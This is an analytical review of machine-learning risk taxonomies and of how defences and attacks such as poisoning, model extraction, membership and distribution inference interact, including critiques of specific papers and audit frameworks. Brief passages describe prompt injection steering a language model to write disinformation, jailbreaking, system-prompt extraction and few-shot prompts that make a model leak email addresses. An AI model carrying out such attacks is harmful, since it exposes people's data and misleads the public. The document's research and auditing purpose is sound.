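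To predict whether two attacks can help each other, the authors compare what the first attack changes or reveals with what the second depends on. Their tables cover 37 pairs: poisoning with each of the seven other risks, and six test-time attacks with one another in both orders. They predict "yes" for 36 of the pairs. Always answering "yes" would do almost as well, so a successful "yes" is weak evidence for the method, and the single "no" is a better test of it.

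One of the authors' five new cases concerns poisoning followed by model extraction. They planted backdoors in image classifiers and then extracted copies. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, a copy made with 25,000 queries agreed with a clean original on 67% of test pictures. When 5% of the training data was poisoned, agreement dropped to 40%. As predicted, poisoning hadn't helped the extractor. But it had also cut the original model's accuracy from 62% to 34%, which its owner would surely notice. On the easier CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the original's accuracy fell from 87% to 78% and agreement fell from 90% to 84%. A stealthier poison might have made no difference to extraction.

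In the other four cases the first attack helped the second, but by very different amounts. Extraction helped distribution inference most clearly. The adversary had to tell whether one sex made up 45% or 55% of the celebrity photographs used to train a model. It was right 70% of the time using shadow models trained without access to the target, and 98% or 99% of the time using shadow models extracted from the target, depending on whether they shared the target's design.

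In the remaining three cases, one adversary reconstructed training records from the model's gradients, and the other mixed them into the data for its shadow models. Distribution inference improved again, from 63% to 88% in the best setting. Attribute inference gained four to five points on a scale where guessing scores 50. Membership inference barely improved on one of its two data sets, where the share of members it found at a fixed low false-alarm rate rose from 2.5% to 2.8%. On the other data set, the share rose from 1.5% to 3.5%, then fell to 2.1% when reconstructed records made up three quarters of the replaced data. Aalto University's Secure Systems Group, summarizing the work in *Colluding Adversaries in Machine Learning Pipelines* (2026), rates the potential for collusion as high in all four cases, which seems too strong for membership inference.

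Whether collusion is worthwhile also depends on the second adversary's threat model. A participant in federated learning who already sees the income model's parameters has no use for an extracted copy, and someone who holds all the training data doesn't need reconstructed records. Duddu and colleagues revised their method to account for this. The same reasoning raises a doubt about the reconstruction tests, because the first adversary there has white-box access and could presumably pass on the model itself along with the records.

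The 2026 paper takes the list of eight risks from the taxonomy but does not use the three categories in any of these predictions, and its results would be the same without them. Poisoning and extraction are both security risks on the list, and reconstruction and the three attacks it helped are all privacy risks, so only extraction followed by distribution inference combines risks from different categories. NIST classifies extraction as a privacy risk, so under its scheme that pair would fall within privacy, and the pair of poisoning and extraction would combine two categories instead. The earlier literature shows more interactions between categories, with poisoning worsening all four privacy risks as well as discrimination.

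### Same names, different contents

Duddu co-wrote the original paper, the Amulet paper and the paper on collusion. The list is therefore a vocabulary shared within one circle of researchers rather than a standard adopted across the field, and it has changed even within that circle.

The most obvious source of error is the codes each paper uses for risks and defences. The first two papers use letters with numbers, but the second swaps the numbers for data reconstruction and attribute inference, and also those for watermarking and fingerprinting. The collusion paper uses shortened names instead of numbers. In the 2024 paper, a passage on distribution inference ends with the code for attribute inference, apparently by mistake. Writing the names out avoids confusion when copying a result from one paper into a table built on another.

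Waheed and colleagues also changed the defences. They dropped explanations, so their six defences can't be used to check what the original paper reported about the side effects of explaining predictions. They narrowed group fairness to one method, adversarial debiasing. They broadened outlier removal to outlier detection, which includes suppressing the effect of suspicious records during training and pruning the model afterwards.

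Data reconstruction has changed meaning most often. It can mean recovering whole training records or, in Amulet, class averages, and the experiments add other versions. In Duddu and colleagues' experiment, the adversary sees an income model's prediction for an unknown person and tries to reconstruct that person's attributes, whether or not the person was in the training data. The collusion paper's definition covers both inputs and training records, and the paper's experiments use gradients that an ordinary user of a model would never see.

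These versions also differ in what they measure. When Waheed and colleagues ran the class-average attack on photographs of faces sorted into two classes, the reconstruction error was about 0.2. Earlier researchers had reported about 0.1 for the same attack with eight classes. Waheed and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of classes, because people in a smaller class resemble their average more closely. The measured risk can double or halve for reasons unrelated to how much the model reveals about any one person. A finding that a defence "reduces data reconstruction" is therefore incomplete until one knows which attack the researchers ran.

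Other entries have broadened to cover newer models. In the collusion paper, evasion includes jailbreaking, which NIST treats as misuse, and attribute inference includes extracting personal details from a language model. The authors leave out inputs designed to waste a model's energy or time, which NIST files under availability, and attacks that infer a model's design from the physical behaviour of its hardware. They consider these attacks too little studied to connect with the other risks. *Deployment Concerns in Machine Learning Systems*, Duddu's doctoral thesis at the University of Waterloo, adds transparency and safety to security, privacy and fairness in the risks whose defences it covers.

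## Two taxonomies built around people harmed and audit duties

NIST's taxonomy and the eight-risk list both describe what can go wrong with a model, but a hospital can't use them to find out which people a failure would hurt or which law requires it to check. Researchers at KDDI Research, part of a Japanese telecommunications group, built a taxonomy to identify the people harmed, and Eticas, a firm that audits AI systems, built one to identify the legal duties to check.

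### The AI Security Map

*AI Security Map* (Kato, Hasegawa and colleagues, 2025) divides the subject into two parts. The first covers nine qualities an AI system should have: confidentiality, integrity, availability, explainability, output fairness, safety, accuracy, controllability and trustworthiness. The second covers 20 areas where AI affects the outside world, from privacy and copyright to medical care and military use. The paper calls these qualities and areas "elements" and lists 19 negative impacts on systems and 36 on people under them.

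The taxonomy's first half covers damage to the information system, and its second half covers harm to people. The second half sorts impacts by who suffers them: 12 fall on consumers (people or organizations that use AI), 13 on non-consumers, nine on society and two on the companies that provide AI systems. Entries also list causes, defences and links to the other half.

The links let a reader trace a harm back to its source. Suppose an attacker violates a language model's integrity by injecting a prompt. The administrators lose control of the output, the attacker has the model write disinformation, and people who have never used the model make decisions based on what they read. Harm can also occur when nothing in the system fails. For example, a criminal who uses a language model to write malware benefits from its accuracy and availability.

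Fairness appears in both halves, as output fairness and consumer fairness. Bias in training data counts as a cause, so the map covers an income model trained on decades of unequal pay, even though nobody attacked the model. The map is less clear about where the people harmed belong. Kato and colleagues put the loss of job or life opportunities under consumers. But if a bank screens applicants with the income model, the bank is the consumer, so a rejected applicant is a non-consumer, and the list for that group has no fairness heading. Kato and colleagues admit that their groups are too broad.

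Kato and colleagues built the map by hand from papers and guidelines, and it has some gaps and repetitions. Plagiarism is one of the 20 outside elements but has no impact of its own. Five of the 36 impacts on people repeat an entry for another group word for word. The conclusion that confidentiality tends to be the main target of attacks is based partly on its having five impacts, while integrity and availability have four each. That difference would disappear if two similar confidentiality entries were merged, such as the leakage and the reconstruction of training data.

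### The Eticas taxonomy

*The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) sorts risks for auditors. Version 3.0.0 has 10 categories, 21 sub-groups and 70 subcategories. The authors based the structure on Eticas's audits of more than fifty systems in twelve sectors, and they acknowledge that it reflects the systems they happened to see. They also disclose that Eticas sells audits.

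| | AI Security Map | Eticas taxonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Confidentiality, integrity, availability, cyber attack | Security and Misuse |
| Privacy | Privacy, which suffers when confidentiality fails | Privacy and Confidentiality |
| Fairness | Output fairness, consumer fairness | Bias and Fairness |
| Further categories | Five more system qualities and 17 more outside elements, such as copyright, reputation and critical infrastructure | Reliability, Governance, Environmental Impact, Transparency and Explainability, Agentic AI, Autonomy and Agency, Organisational Readiness |

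Each subcategory should need only one test protocol, so the authors split any risk that needs two methods and merge risks that auditors would always test together. Some of the larger divisions also reflect differences in method. Deliberate attacks, including model extraction, go under Security and Misuse, while unintended failures go under Reliability, because threat modelling and quality assurance are different disciplines. Bias and Fairness has three sub-groups, whereas the eight-risk list has a single fairness entry. Unequal outcomes require statistics on demographic groups, stereotyped content requires human readers, and bias that builds up over time requires long-term monitoring.

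Galdon Clavell and colleagues also separate a risk from its mechanisms, the ways it shows up. Disparate impact on protected groups, for example, has four mechanisms: compounded disadvantage for people in several groups, barriers for people with disabilities, poorer service for some groups, and uneven allocation of opportunities. An auditor can add a test for each mechanism without redefining the risk.

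Eticas publishes the 32 subcategories it considers established, but not the 38 it calls emerging. It also withholds most of the mechanisms and test thresholds. This is still more open than version 1.4.0, when Eticas kept every subcategory internal.

### Extraction of training data in both schemes

If an adversary recovers a survey respondent's record from the income model, three entries in the map might apply, all under confidentiality: leakage of training data, leakage of personal information, and reconstruction of training data. All three link to the same outside elements, namely privacy, copyright, reputation, psychological impact and legal compliance. The map lists the privacy violation under non-consumers, which fits a respondent who never used the model.

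The map's details are less reliable. It lists membership inference as the only attack for leakage of training data, but membership inference doesn't recover records. The entry for leaked training data links to copyright, but the copyright entry links only to integrity and controllability. The map also lists differential privacy as a defence against both data leaks and model theft, although it offers no guarantee against model extraction. The map is therefore better for finding possible consequences than for choosing a defence.

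Eticas puts extraction under Privacy and Confidentiality, in a sub-group for leaks from the model itself. Such leaks need their own tests because an adversary can get the data without ever touching a database. The paper's worked example, sensitive information leakage, has four mechanisms:

- memorization, where the model reproduces personal data from its training;
- disclosure, where it reveals data that someone entered while using it;
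- contamination between customers who share a system;
- extraction of the system prompt, the developer's hidden instructions.

The last two have no working test. Memorization and disclosure are each tested on a severity scale from 0 to 5. Memorization reaches 5 at a 30% extraction rate, while disclosure reaches it at 60%, because a person who typed in the data has some awareness of the exposure. The difference in thresholds is sensible, but it fits the placing rule poorly. The two mechanisms also need different probes and data, so a strict one-protocol rule would make them separate subcategories.

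The paper assigns a grade only for disclosure. An early version of GPT-4 revealed email addresses in 0% of trials when the prompt contained no example of a leak, 51% after one example and 84% after three. These rates correspond to severities of 1, 4 and 5, and the worst severity determines the grade, which is E, the lowest. Using the worst case makes sense here, since an average of 45% would hide both that the model revealed no addresses by default and how easily examples changed that. The rates come from DecodingTrust, a benchmark published in 2023, so the paper demonstrates the grading rather than reporting a new audit. It reports no result for memorization, the mechanism that covers extraction of training data.

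### Links to laws and standards

Galdon Clavell and colleagues tie personal data leakage to seven outside frameworks. They record exact matches with four:

- AIUC-1, a certification standard for AI agents;
- the repository described in MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, which collects over 1,700 risks from 74 frameworks;
- AIR 2024, a list of 314 risk types drawn from regulations and company policies;
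- IBM's *AI Risk Atlas* (2025).

NIST's generative AI profile and a privacy vocabulary from the web standards body W3C are close matches. The EU AI Act is a narrow match, meaning its provision covers only part of the risk. ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how organizations manage AI, isn't among the seven, but Eticas ties the standard's data controls to the privacy category as a whole.

Article 15(5) of the AI Act, as shown on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, lists confidentiality breaches among the cyber-attacks that providers of high-risk systems must guard against, alongside poisoning and adversarial examples. The same leak is therefore a privacy risk for Eticas and a cybersecurity matter under the Act. If an ordinary user receives somebody else's data by accident, however, there may be no attack for Article 15(5) to cover. Galdon Clavell and colleagues also note that the Act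 requires "appropriate" levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity without defining how to assess them. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies further legal problems with these provisions.

A match between categories doesn't establish compliance. Galdon Clavell and colleagues go too far when they write that mapping a risk once "discharges evidence against all seven regimes at the conceptual level". The AI Act is binding law, NIST's profile is voluntary guidance, and a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 concerns an organization's procedures rather than a model's behaviour. According to *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026), such differences in legal status, in who is governed and in what counts as a risk determine whether a mapping is sound or "silently fails". Galdon Clavell and colleagues are more careful about disparate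 impact, where they record nine close matches, one broad match and no exact ones, reasoning that a harm is a different kind of thing from a duty to carry out an impact assessment.

Laws also change. The paper, dated July 2026, gives Article 10(5) of the AI Act as an anchor for privacy. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published on July 24, amended the Act, and the legislative tracker BILL lists Article 10(5) among the provisions it deleted. A new Article 4a allows limited processing of sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias. Article 15 now applies from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of high-risk system, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*. Eticas reviews its mappings by hand and seems right to call them tentative.

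### What these schemes offer, and what they cost

Links to specific laws help an organization decide who is responsible for what. Under Article 13, providers must give information to deployers, the organizations that use a system. Under Article 86, a person affected by certain decisions can demand an explanation from the deployer. Both appear under Transparency and Explainability, so a bank using somebody else's model can see that some duties are its own. The Governance category covers cases where nobody was assigned a duty. Galdon Clavell and colleagues argue that most real failures happen this way, for example when no process required a fairness check before deployment, but they base this on audit experience rather than data.

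Auditors can also use the schemes to translate between frameworks. Eticas publishes its taxonomy in a machine-readable format, and IBM has included it in Risk Atlas Nexus, a tool that stores several taxonomies and the links between them. An auditor can label a finding once and look up related entries in the other taxonomies. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026) notes that taxonomies for particular types of AI system usually exist only as text in research papers.

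However, software will repeat any mistake in the links. An earlier Eticas file lists NIST's category of harmful bias as a close match for Bias and Fairness, but also as narrower than representational harm, which is only one part of Bias and Fairness. Some of the labels suggest that the auditors probably had just one aspect of NIST's category in mind, but a program that follows the identifiers would miss this.

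A third use is to find risks that nobody tests. A mechanism without a test stays in the Eticas taxonomy as an empty slot. Its authors have run the full grading procedure on only some privacy and fairness subcategories. They have also defined methods for reliability, security and governance, but haven't reported a full run on those. The other five categories are outside this core. When they compared the taxonomy with the 12 risk areas in NIST's generative AI profile, it covered seven directly and four partly, but missed intellectual property. Researchers have applied the same idea to regulation. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026) draws on a project that scored more than 1,000 laws, standards and other documents on how fully they cover each of MIT's 24 types of risk.

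Adding categories creates more overlap. Eticas acknowledged in the earlier file that Agentic AI overlaps with Autonomy and Agency, and both categories are still in version 3.0.0. Neither scheme has a place to record how a defence against one risk changes another. The map lists differential privacy as a defence against leaks and bias detection as a defence against unfair output, but doesn't connect them. If a new defence raised a model's privacy grade from E to B, the auditor would find no instruction in the Eticas scheme to repeat the fairness tests.

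### Whether two people would classify a risk the same way

Neither paper reports whether two people using its categories independently would agree. In one small trial, Kato and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 a list of negative impacts and a news article about AI misused for cyber attacks. The model picked out impacts on four system elements and two outside elements. They were pleased that one of these, the principle that AI should benefit humans, was not obvious from the article. But they had told the model to pick only impacts that the article explicitly stated, so it may have been wrong to include this one. In a progress report for fiscal 2024, Hidano, who leads the project behind the map, described plans for user surveys to check the map's validity. The Eticas run on benchmark data shows that the grading procedure works from start to finish, but not that a second auditor would choose the same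 subcategories or reach the same grade.

Other projects have measured agreement, often with Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here *P*_o is the share of items on which two people agree, and *P*_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The correction matters most for rare categories, and a taxonomy with 70 subcategories is likely to have many of them. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) classifies responses to AI incidents. Its two annotators agreed on whether a label for conflict-of-interest protections applied in 97% of 300 records. Kappa was only 0.17, because both applied the label to just one record, while the first annotator alone applied it to two others and the second alone to seven.

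Results for risks are mixed. *Unmitigated?* (2026) used MIT's categories to classify passages in company reports. On the easier question of whether a passage acknowledged any AI risk, kappa was 0.43 to 0.72 between pairs of human coders and 0.64 to 0.88 between a language model and the humans. For *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), two coders independently labelled 150 of 1,331 AI incidents involving children. Their agreement was acceptable on the type of harm but only moderate on how the system had failed. This result slightly favours schemes that start from harm, at least for incidents that have already happened. An auditor has to classify harms before they occur, which is probably harder.

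## Predicting how a defence against one risk changes another

Sorting risks into categories doesn't show how a defence against one risk will affect the others. Duddu and colleagues predict these side effects using their conjecture about overfitting and memorization. A defence may increase, reduce or depend on either one, and many attacks exploit them.

### Overfitting and memorization

Overfitting is a property of a whole model. Duddu and colleagues measure it with the generalization error:

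$$G_{err} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{test}}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x),y)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{train}}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x),y)\big]$$

The generalisation gap is a model's average loss on new records minus its average loss on training records. In practice, the gap in accuracy between the two sets serves as a substitute. For the income model that resisted membership inference, the accuracy gap was only 0.6 points.

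Memorization is a property of a single record. Take a record *i* with attributes *x*_i and label *y*_i in a training set *S*, and call the training procedure *A*. The memorization score is

$$\text{mem}(A,S,i) = \Pr_{f\leftarrow A(S)}\big[f(x_i)=y_i\big] - \Pr_{f\leftarrow A(S\setminus i)}\big[f(x_i)=y_i\big]$$

Both terms are probabilities because two training runs on the same data rarely produce the same model. Suppose the income data include a record of a surgeon who earned under $50,000. If 95% of models trained with that record label it correctly, and 20% of models trained without it do, the score is 0.75. An ordinary record scores near zero, since a model can learn to label it correctly from the other records. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) describes the score as an example's influence on itself, and notes that models memorize atypical and mislabelled records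 most.

Duddu and colleagues used synthetic data to show that overfitting and memorization can each occur without the other. They trained a small network to separate two classes. When the training classes lay far apart but noise pushed some test records across the boundary, the model overfitted without memorizing anything. When the training classes lay close together but the test records were still easy to separate, memorization was high even though there was no gap between training and test accuracy. The overfitting example is a little artificial because noise was added only to the test records, so the gap came from a mismatch between the training and test data rather than from anything unusual the model had learned. Duddu and colleagues expect real models to show both properties, and the rest of their analysis assumes this.

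A remedy for overfitting may leave memorization in place. *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (2025) quotes earlier work in which memorization began early in training and persisted despite early stopping (ending training sooner) and dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training). But those researchers hadn't searched for the best settings, and another study the paper cites concluded that such remedies could offer a better trade-off than differential privacy.

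### The eight factors

Computing a memorization score means training many models with and without a record. For their predictions, Duddu and colleagues instead use eight factors that influence overfitting, memorization or both:

- **Size of the training data.** More records reduce overfitting.
- **Tail length.** Data have a long tail when many classes contain few records. Models tend to memorize records from the tail.
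- **Number of attributes.** The more attributes a record has, the less a model memorizes each one.
- **Priority of stable attributes.** A stable attribute keeps its relation to the label when the data change, and a spurious one doesn't. Models that rely on stable attributes generalize better.
- **Smoothness of the loss curve.** If the loss is uneven, training can settle into a dip around a difficult record.
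- **Distinguishability of observables.** This is how easily an adversary can tell data sets, subgroups or models apart from what is visible of a model.
- **Distance to the decision boundary.** The boundary is where the prediction switches from one class to another. Memorized records tend to lie near it.
- **Model capacity.** A model with more parameters can memorize more.

Duddu and colleagues then reviewed the literature and gave each defence and risk an arrow for each factor known to be linked to it. An up arrow means that the defence's effectiveness, or the danger from the risk, rises as the factor increases, and a down arrow means that it falls.

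| Factor | Defences ↑ | Defences ↓ | Risks ↑ | Risks ↓ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of training data | Adversarial training | | | Membership inference |
| Tail length | Outlier removal, watermarking | Adversarial training, differential privacy | All except unauthorized model ownership | |
| Number of attributes | | Explanations | | Data reconstruction |
| Priority of stable attributes | Adversarial training, differential privacy, group fairness | | Distribution inference | Membership inference, attribute inference |
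| Smoothness of loss curve | Adversarial training | Differential privacy | | Evasion |
| Distinguishability between data sets | Adversarial training, explanations | Differential privacy | Membership inference, data reconstruction, distribution inference | |
| Distinguishability between subgroups | Explanations | Group fairness | Data reconstruction, attribute inference, discriminatory behaviour | |
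| Distinguishability between models | | Watermarking, fingerprinting | | |
| Distance to decision boundary | Adversarial training | Fingerprinting, differential privacy, group fairness | | Evasion, membership inference |
| Model capacity | Adversarial training, watermarking | Differential privacy | Poisoning, membership inference, distribution inference | Unauthorized model ownership |

An arrow for a defence can mean either that the defence changes a factor or that the factor affects how well the defence works. Adversarial training has an up arrow for smoothness because it makes the loss curve smoother. It also has an up arrow for capacity, but only because it works better in large models. Adversarial training doesn't change the number of parameters, so the capacity arrow is weaker evidence of a side effect.

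### The prediction rule

Duddu and colleagues call their method a guideline, because they think an exact algorithm would be difficult to create. It has four steps:

1. Find the factors that the defence and the risk share.
2. Compare the arrows for each shared factor. If they point the same way, the factor suggests that the defence raises the risk. If they point in opposite directions, it suggests that the defence lowers the risk.
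3. If all the shared factors agree, accept their answer. If they disagree, use expert knowledge to decide which factor is dominant, and follow that one.
4. Run an experiment, and check whether the remaining factors alter the result.

The dominant factors are usually smoothness, distinguishability and distance to the boundary. Duddu and colleagues call these active in their slides, because attacks exploit them. The other five, the passive factors, describe the data or the model's design, and Duddu and colleagues say they stay constant when someone tests a defence. That is a good reason to give them less weight, but it also makes it hard to see how a passive factor could cause a side effect by itself.

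### Outlier removal and the privacy onion

Outlier removal has only one arrow in the table, an up arrow for tail length, because a long tail contains more memorized outliers and makes them easier to detect. Membership inference also has an up arrow for tail length. Because both arrows point the same way, removing outliers should make membership inference easier.

The main evidence comes from *The Privacy Onion Effect* (Carlini, Papernot and colleagues, 2022). The researchers used an attack that infers whether a record was in a model's training set by comparing the model's output on that record with the outputs of shadow models trained with and without it. They trained 200,000 models to score how easily each of the 50,000 training photographs in CIFAR-10 could be attacked, then removed the 5,000 easiest to attack, retrained and attacked again. When allowed to wrongly flag only 0.01% of non-members,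 the attack originally found 1.5% of all members but only 0.1% of the 45,000 that would remain. After the removal, it found 0.6% of those 45,000.

Removing the most exposed records made others more exposed. The attack then found a smaller share of the training data overall, but it succeeded about six times as often on the records that remained, which is presumably why Duddu and colleagues call the risk "arguably worse".

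The choice between these two measures can have legal consequences. *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (Brännvall, Forsgren and colleagues, 2026) discusses draft European guidelines under which data are anonymous only if the likelihood of re-identification is insignificant for every individual, so improving the average alone wouldn't be enough. The onion effect also means that a privacy audit applies only to the exact data set the auditor tested, because someone who was safe then may be exposed after other people withdraw their records.

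Carlini and colleagues ruled out several explanations. Measurement noise was negligible, since two independent sets of 100,000 models gave almost identical scores. The smaller data set wasn't the cause, because removing 5,000 random photographs left the attack about as successful as before. The effect also persisted after they deleted duplicates. To test whether the outliers had been using up the network's capacity to memorize, they replaced the outliers with 5,000 randomly labelled pictures from another data set. The remaining photographs were still exposed.

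The best explanation is that outliers mask similar records nearby. For ten of the newly exposed photographs, removing the 25 most influential others produced more than half of the increase from removing all 5,000. Carlini and colleagues compare this to a support vector machine, whose boundary depends only on the training records closest to it. If someone deletes those records, the boundary depends on the next closest ones.

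The rule therefore correctly predicts the effect on membership inference, but for a doubtful reason. Its arrows concern data with a long tail, whereas removing outliers shortens the tail, which by the table's logic should make membership inference harder. Masking isn't one of the eight factors, and outlier removal has no arrow for the nearest match, distance to the boundary.

A later study suggests that the problem may extend beyond outliers. *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* (Fu, Naderloui and colleagues, 2026) tested five ways of making a model forget chosen records, including full retraining. In all 15 combinations of method and data set, a standard attack then correctly identified more of the retained records as training data, by about 3 to 15 percentage points. But this measure counts only correct flags on retained records, so it would also rise if the attack flagged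 more records of every kind. Fu and colleagues also didn't set out to remove the most vulnerable records, and Carlini and colleagues had found almost no change after random removal. The two studies may have measured different effects.

Duddu and colleagues report that removing outliers also makes attribute inference more effective, again because new records become vulnerable. It can increase discriminatory behaviour too, because an outlier detector may wrongly flag minority records as bad data. In the income data, a detector might discard women with very high earnings because there are so few of them, and the retrained model would then have fewer examples for recognizing such women. Collecting more data doesn't necessarily help, since one study found that a larger data set led to more minority records being classed as outliers.

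The survey records that outlier removal helps against evasion, because altered inputs often look like outliers and a detector can catch them before they reach the model. But this involves screening inputs at deployment, which is a different procedure from cleaning the training data. Nobody had tested how outlier removal affects data reconstruction or distribution inference, but Duddu and colleagues expect it to make both risks worse.

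Tail length has an up arrow for seven of the eight risks, so the rule implies that outlier removal raises all seven. One of them is poisoning, the risk that outlier removal is meant to reduce. Duddu and colleagues list poisoning and evasion among the cases their guideline can't handle, because a single passive factor isn't enough to base a prediction on.

### When the factors disagree

Differential privacy and evasion share three factors. Differential privacy has a down arrow for tail length and evasion has an up arrow, which suggests that differential privacy lowers the risk of evasion. Both have down arrows for smoothness and distance to the boundary, which suggests that it raises the risk. Those two factors are active and tail length is passive, so the prediction is that differential privacy makes evasion easier. Most of the evidence in the survey supports this, although one study found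 that the outcome depends on the training settings.

This example is a weak test of dominance, because a simple majority vote would give the same answer. Group fairness and membership inference are a better test. They share one passive factor, the priority of stable attributes, which suggests a lower risk, and one active factor, distance to the boundary, which suggests a higher one. If the active factor dominates, the risk should be higher, and the survey reports that it is.

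Adversarial training and membership inference share six factors:

| Shared factor | Adversarial training | Membership inference | Suggested effect on the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of training data | ↑ | ↓ | Falls |
| Tail length | ↓ | ↑ | Falls |
| Priority of stable attributes | ↑ | ↓ | Falls |
| Distinguishability between data sets | ↑ | ↑ | Rises |
| Distance to decision boundary | ↑ | ↓ | Falls |
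| Model capacity | ↑ | ↑ | Rises |

Four of the six factors suggest that the risk falls, but it rises in the studies that Duddu and colleagues surveyed. Considering only the active factors doesn't resolve this, because distinguishability and distance to the boundary imply opposite changes. An expert has to decide that distinguishability matters more to get the right answer. That choice is reasonable, since membership inference works by telling training records from other records. But it is much easier to make once the result is known, which it wouldn't be for a new defence.

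### How much the method covers

Duddu and colleagues found no earlier research on 14 of the 56 pairs of a defence and a risk. Nobody had measured how watermarks affect the four privacy risks either, so they inferred these four entries from results on poisoning, reasoning that both techniques plant unusual records for the model to memorize. Of the remaining 38 pairs, eight match a defence with a risk it was designed to reduce, so at most 30 are side effects that someone had studied directly.

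The rule makes no prediction for 12 of the 56 pairs, because they share no factor to compare. Seven of those 12 are among the 14 unexplored pairs, where a prediction would be most useful. Fingerprinting accounts for five of the seven, because it has arrows for only two factors.

Duddu and colleagues say the guideline agrees with the survey "in most cases", but don't give a count. The comparison is also partly circular, because some studies supplied both the arrows and the results. For instance, one study found that adversarial training makes membership inference easier, and it is also their source for the distinguishability arrow that predicts this. The fairest tests are therefore their two new experiments on unexplored pairs, which they chose because they already had convenient code.

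### Test one: fairness constraints and data reconstruction

Data reconstruction is easier when a model's outputs are more distinguishable between subgroups. Group fairness makes them less distinguishable, so fairness constraints should make reconstruction harder. Duddu and colleagues expected this benefit to appear only when records have few attributes, because reconstructing many attributes is difficult anyway.

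Researchers trained one income model on 15,470 census records with ten attributes each, and another using adversarial debiasing for race and sex. The attacker used 7,735 records to train a decoder that reconstructs a person's attributes from a prediction, and another 7,735 to test it. The experiment favoured the attacker by assuming they had a perfect copy of the target model.

| | Ordinary model | Debiased model |
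|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 84.4% | 78.0% |
| Lower rate of favourable predictions as a share of the higher, by race | 47% | 94% |
| The same ratio, by sex | 30% | 91% |
| Reconstruction loss, 10 attributes | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| Reconstruction loss, 20 attributes | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Reconstruction loss, 30 attributes | 0.95 | 0.94 |

A higher reconstruction loss means a less successful attack. With 10 attributes, debiasing raised the loss from 0.85 to 0.95, as predicted. With 20 or 30 attributes, debiasing made no clear difference.

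Debiasing removed most of the model's advantage over the roughly 75% accuracy of answering "no" for everybody. The lost accuracy might also explain part of the privacy benefit, because a worse prediction may contain less information about the person. Duddu and colleagues rule this out because accuracy stayed similar as the number of attributes changed. But the debiased model's reconstruction loss barely changed either, so that comparison can't separate the effect of debiasing from the effect of lower accuracy. A better control would be an ordinary model with 78% accuracy.

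More importantly, memorization of training records can't explain this result, because the attacker was reconstructing people from a separate data set, and a model can't have memorized records it never saw. The experiment therefore supports the arrow for distinguishability between subgroups, but not the conjecture about memorization. *SoK: Data Reconstruction Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (2025) calls the relationship between memorization and data reconstruction "surprisingly underexplored".

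### Test two: explanations and distribution inference

The prediction that releasing explanations should make distribution inference easier was less secure than it looked. It was based on both having up arrows for distinguishability between data sets, but that label covers two different things, and evidence for one isn't evidence for the other. For explanations, it means that the explanations differ between records inside and outside the training data, while for distribution inference it means that models trained on differently composed data sets behave differently.

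In the experiment, the attacker tried to tell whether women made up half of an income model's training data or some other share, from 10% to 90%. The attacker trained shadow models on data with each proportion of women, collected their explanations and trained a classifier to tell them apart. Duddu and colleagues tried three explanation methods that score attributes: Integrated Gradients, DeepLift and SmoothGrad. With 42 attributes, the attack was more accurate than the 50% expected from guessing for most proportions.

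They then kept to the easiest case, 50% women against 10%, and varied the size of the model:

| Parameters in the model | Integrated Gradients | DeepLift | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,762 | 47.6% | 49.2% | 53.3% |
| 44,162 | 53.3% | 50.9% | 62.4% |
| 274,434 | 62.6% | 67.7% | 70.2% |
| 733,314 | 69.9% | 73.8% | 74.1% |

The attack's accuracy was close to chance on the smallest model and about 70% to 74% on the largest. All four models had similar accuracy on new records and nearly perfect accuracy on training records, so differences in overfitting don't explain the trend. Duddu and colleagues attribute the trend to memorization, which is plausible, but they didn't measure memorization in either experiment.

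The results for the number of attributes are harder to accept:

| Attributes | Integrated Gradients | DeepLift | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 81.1% | 78.7% | 65.4% |
| 25 | 66.1% | 73.6% | 59.4% |
| 35 | 50.4% | 59.9% | 56.8% |

Duddu and colleagues conclude that more attributes make the attack less successful, but this is unreliable until someone explains a discrepancy between two of their tests. In the attribute test, the attack on Integrated Gradients explanations was right 50.4% of the time with 35 attributes. In the size test, it was right 69.9% of the time on the largest model, which had 42 attributes, as its parameter count confirms. The attack also did better with 42 attributes than with 35 on the other two explanation methods, and on SmoothGrad it did better with 42 than with 15. The two tests may have differed in some setting that the paper doesn't mention.

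The experiment shows that explanations can leak the make-up of the training data. But an attacker may learn as much from the predictions alone, so the experiment doesn't show that releasing explanations increases the risk. Duddu and colleagues compared the attack only with guessing, and say they weren't trying to improve on the best existing attacks.

### The limits Duddu and colleagues acknowledge

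The most important limit is that the arrows show correlation, not causation. The paper suggests reducing side effects by adjusting the factors, for example by adding data, balancing the classes, dropping redundant attributes or pruning the model, but changing a factor helps only if that factor causes the risk. Duddu and colleagues also leave open whether there are causes besides overfitting and memorization.

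The rule cannot predict some pairs because they have too few factors, and others because a factor measures the wrong thing. Tail length describes how records are spread across classes, such as high and low earners, not across subgroups such as women. Yet it is the only factor that discriminatory behaviour shares with either adversarial training or differential privacy. The rule therefore gets two of the most important side effects on fairness wrong. The arrows for tail length suggest that both defences reduce discrimination, but the survey reports that they increase it.

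Changing the threat model can also reverse a result. For example, differential privacy makes distribution inference harder for an adversary who doesn't know about the defence, as the distinguishability arrows suggest. But Duddu and colleagues note that an adversary who does know can train shadow models with differential privacy too, and succeed more often.

The table covers only classifiers, which assign a label to an input. Extending it to models that generate text would require new evidence for the arrows. Side effects are common in language models, where *One Risk Down, Another Up* (2025) found statistically significant ones in 79 of 97 comparisons.

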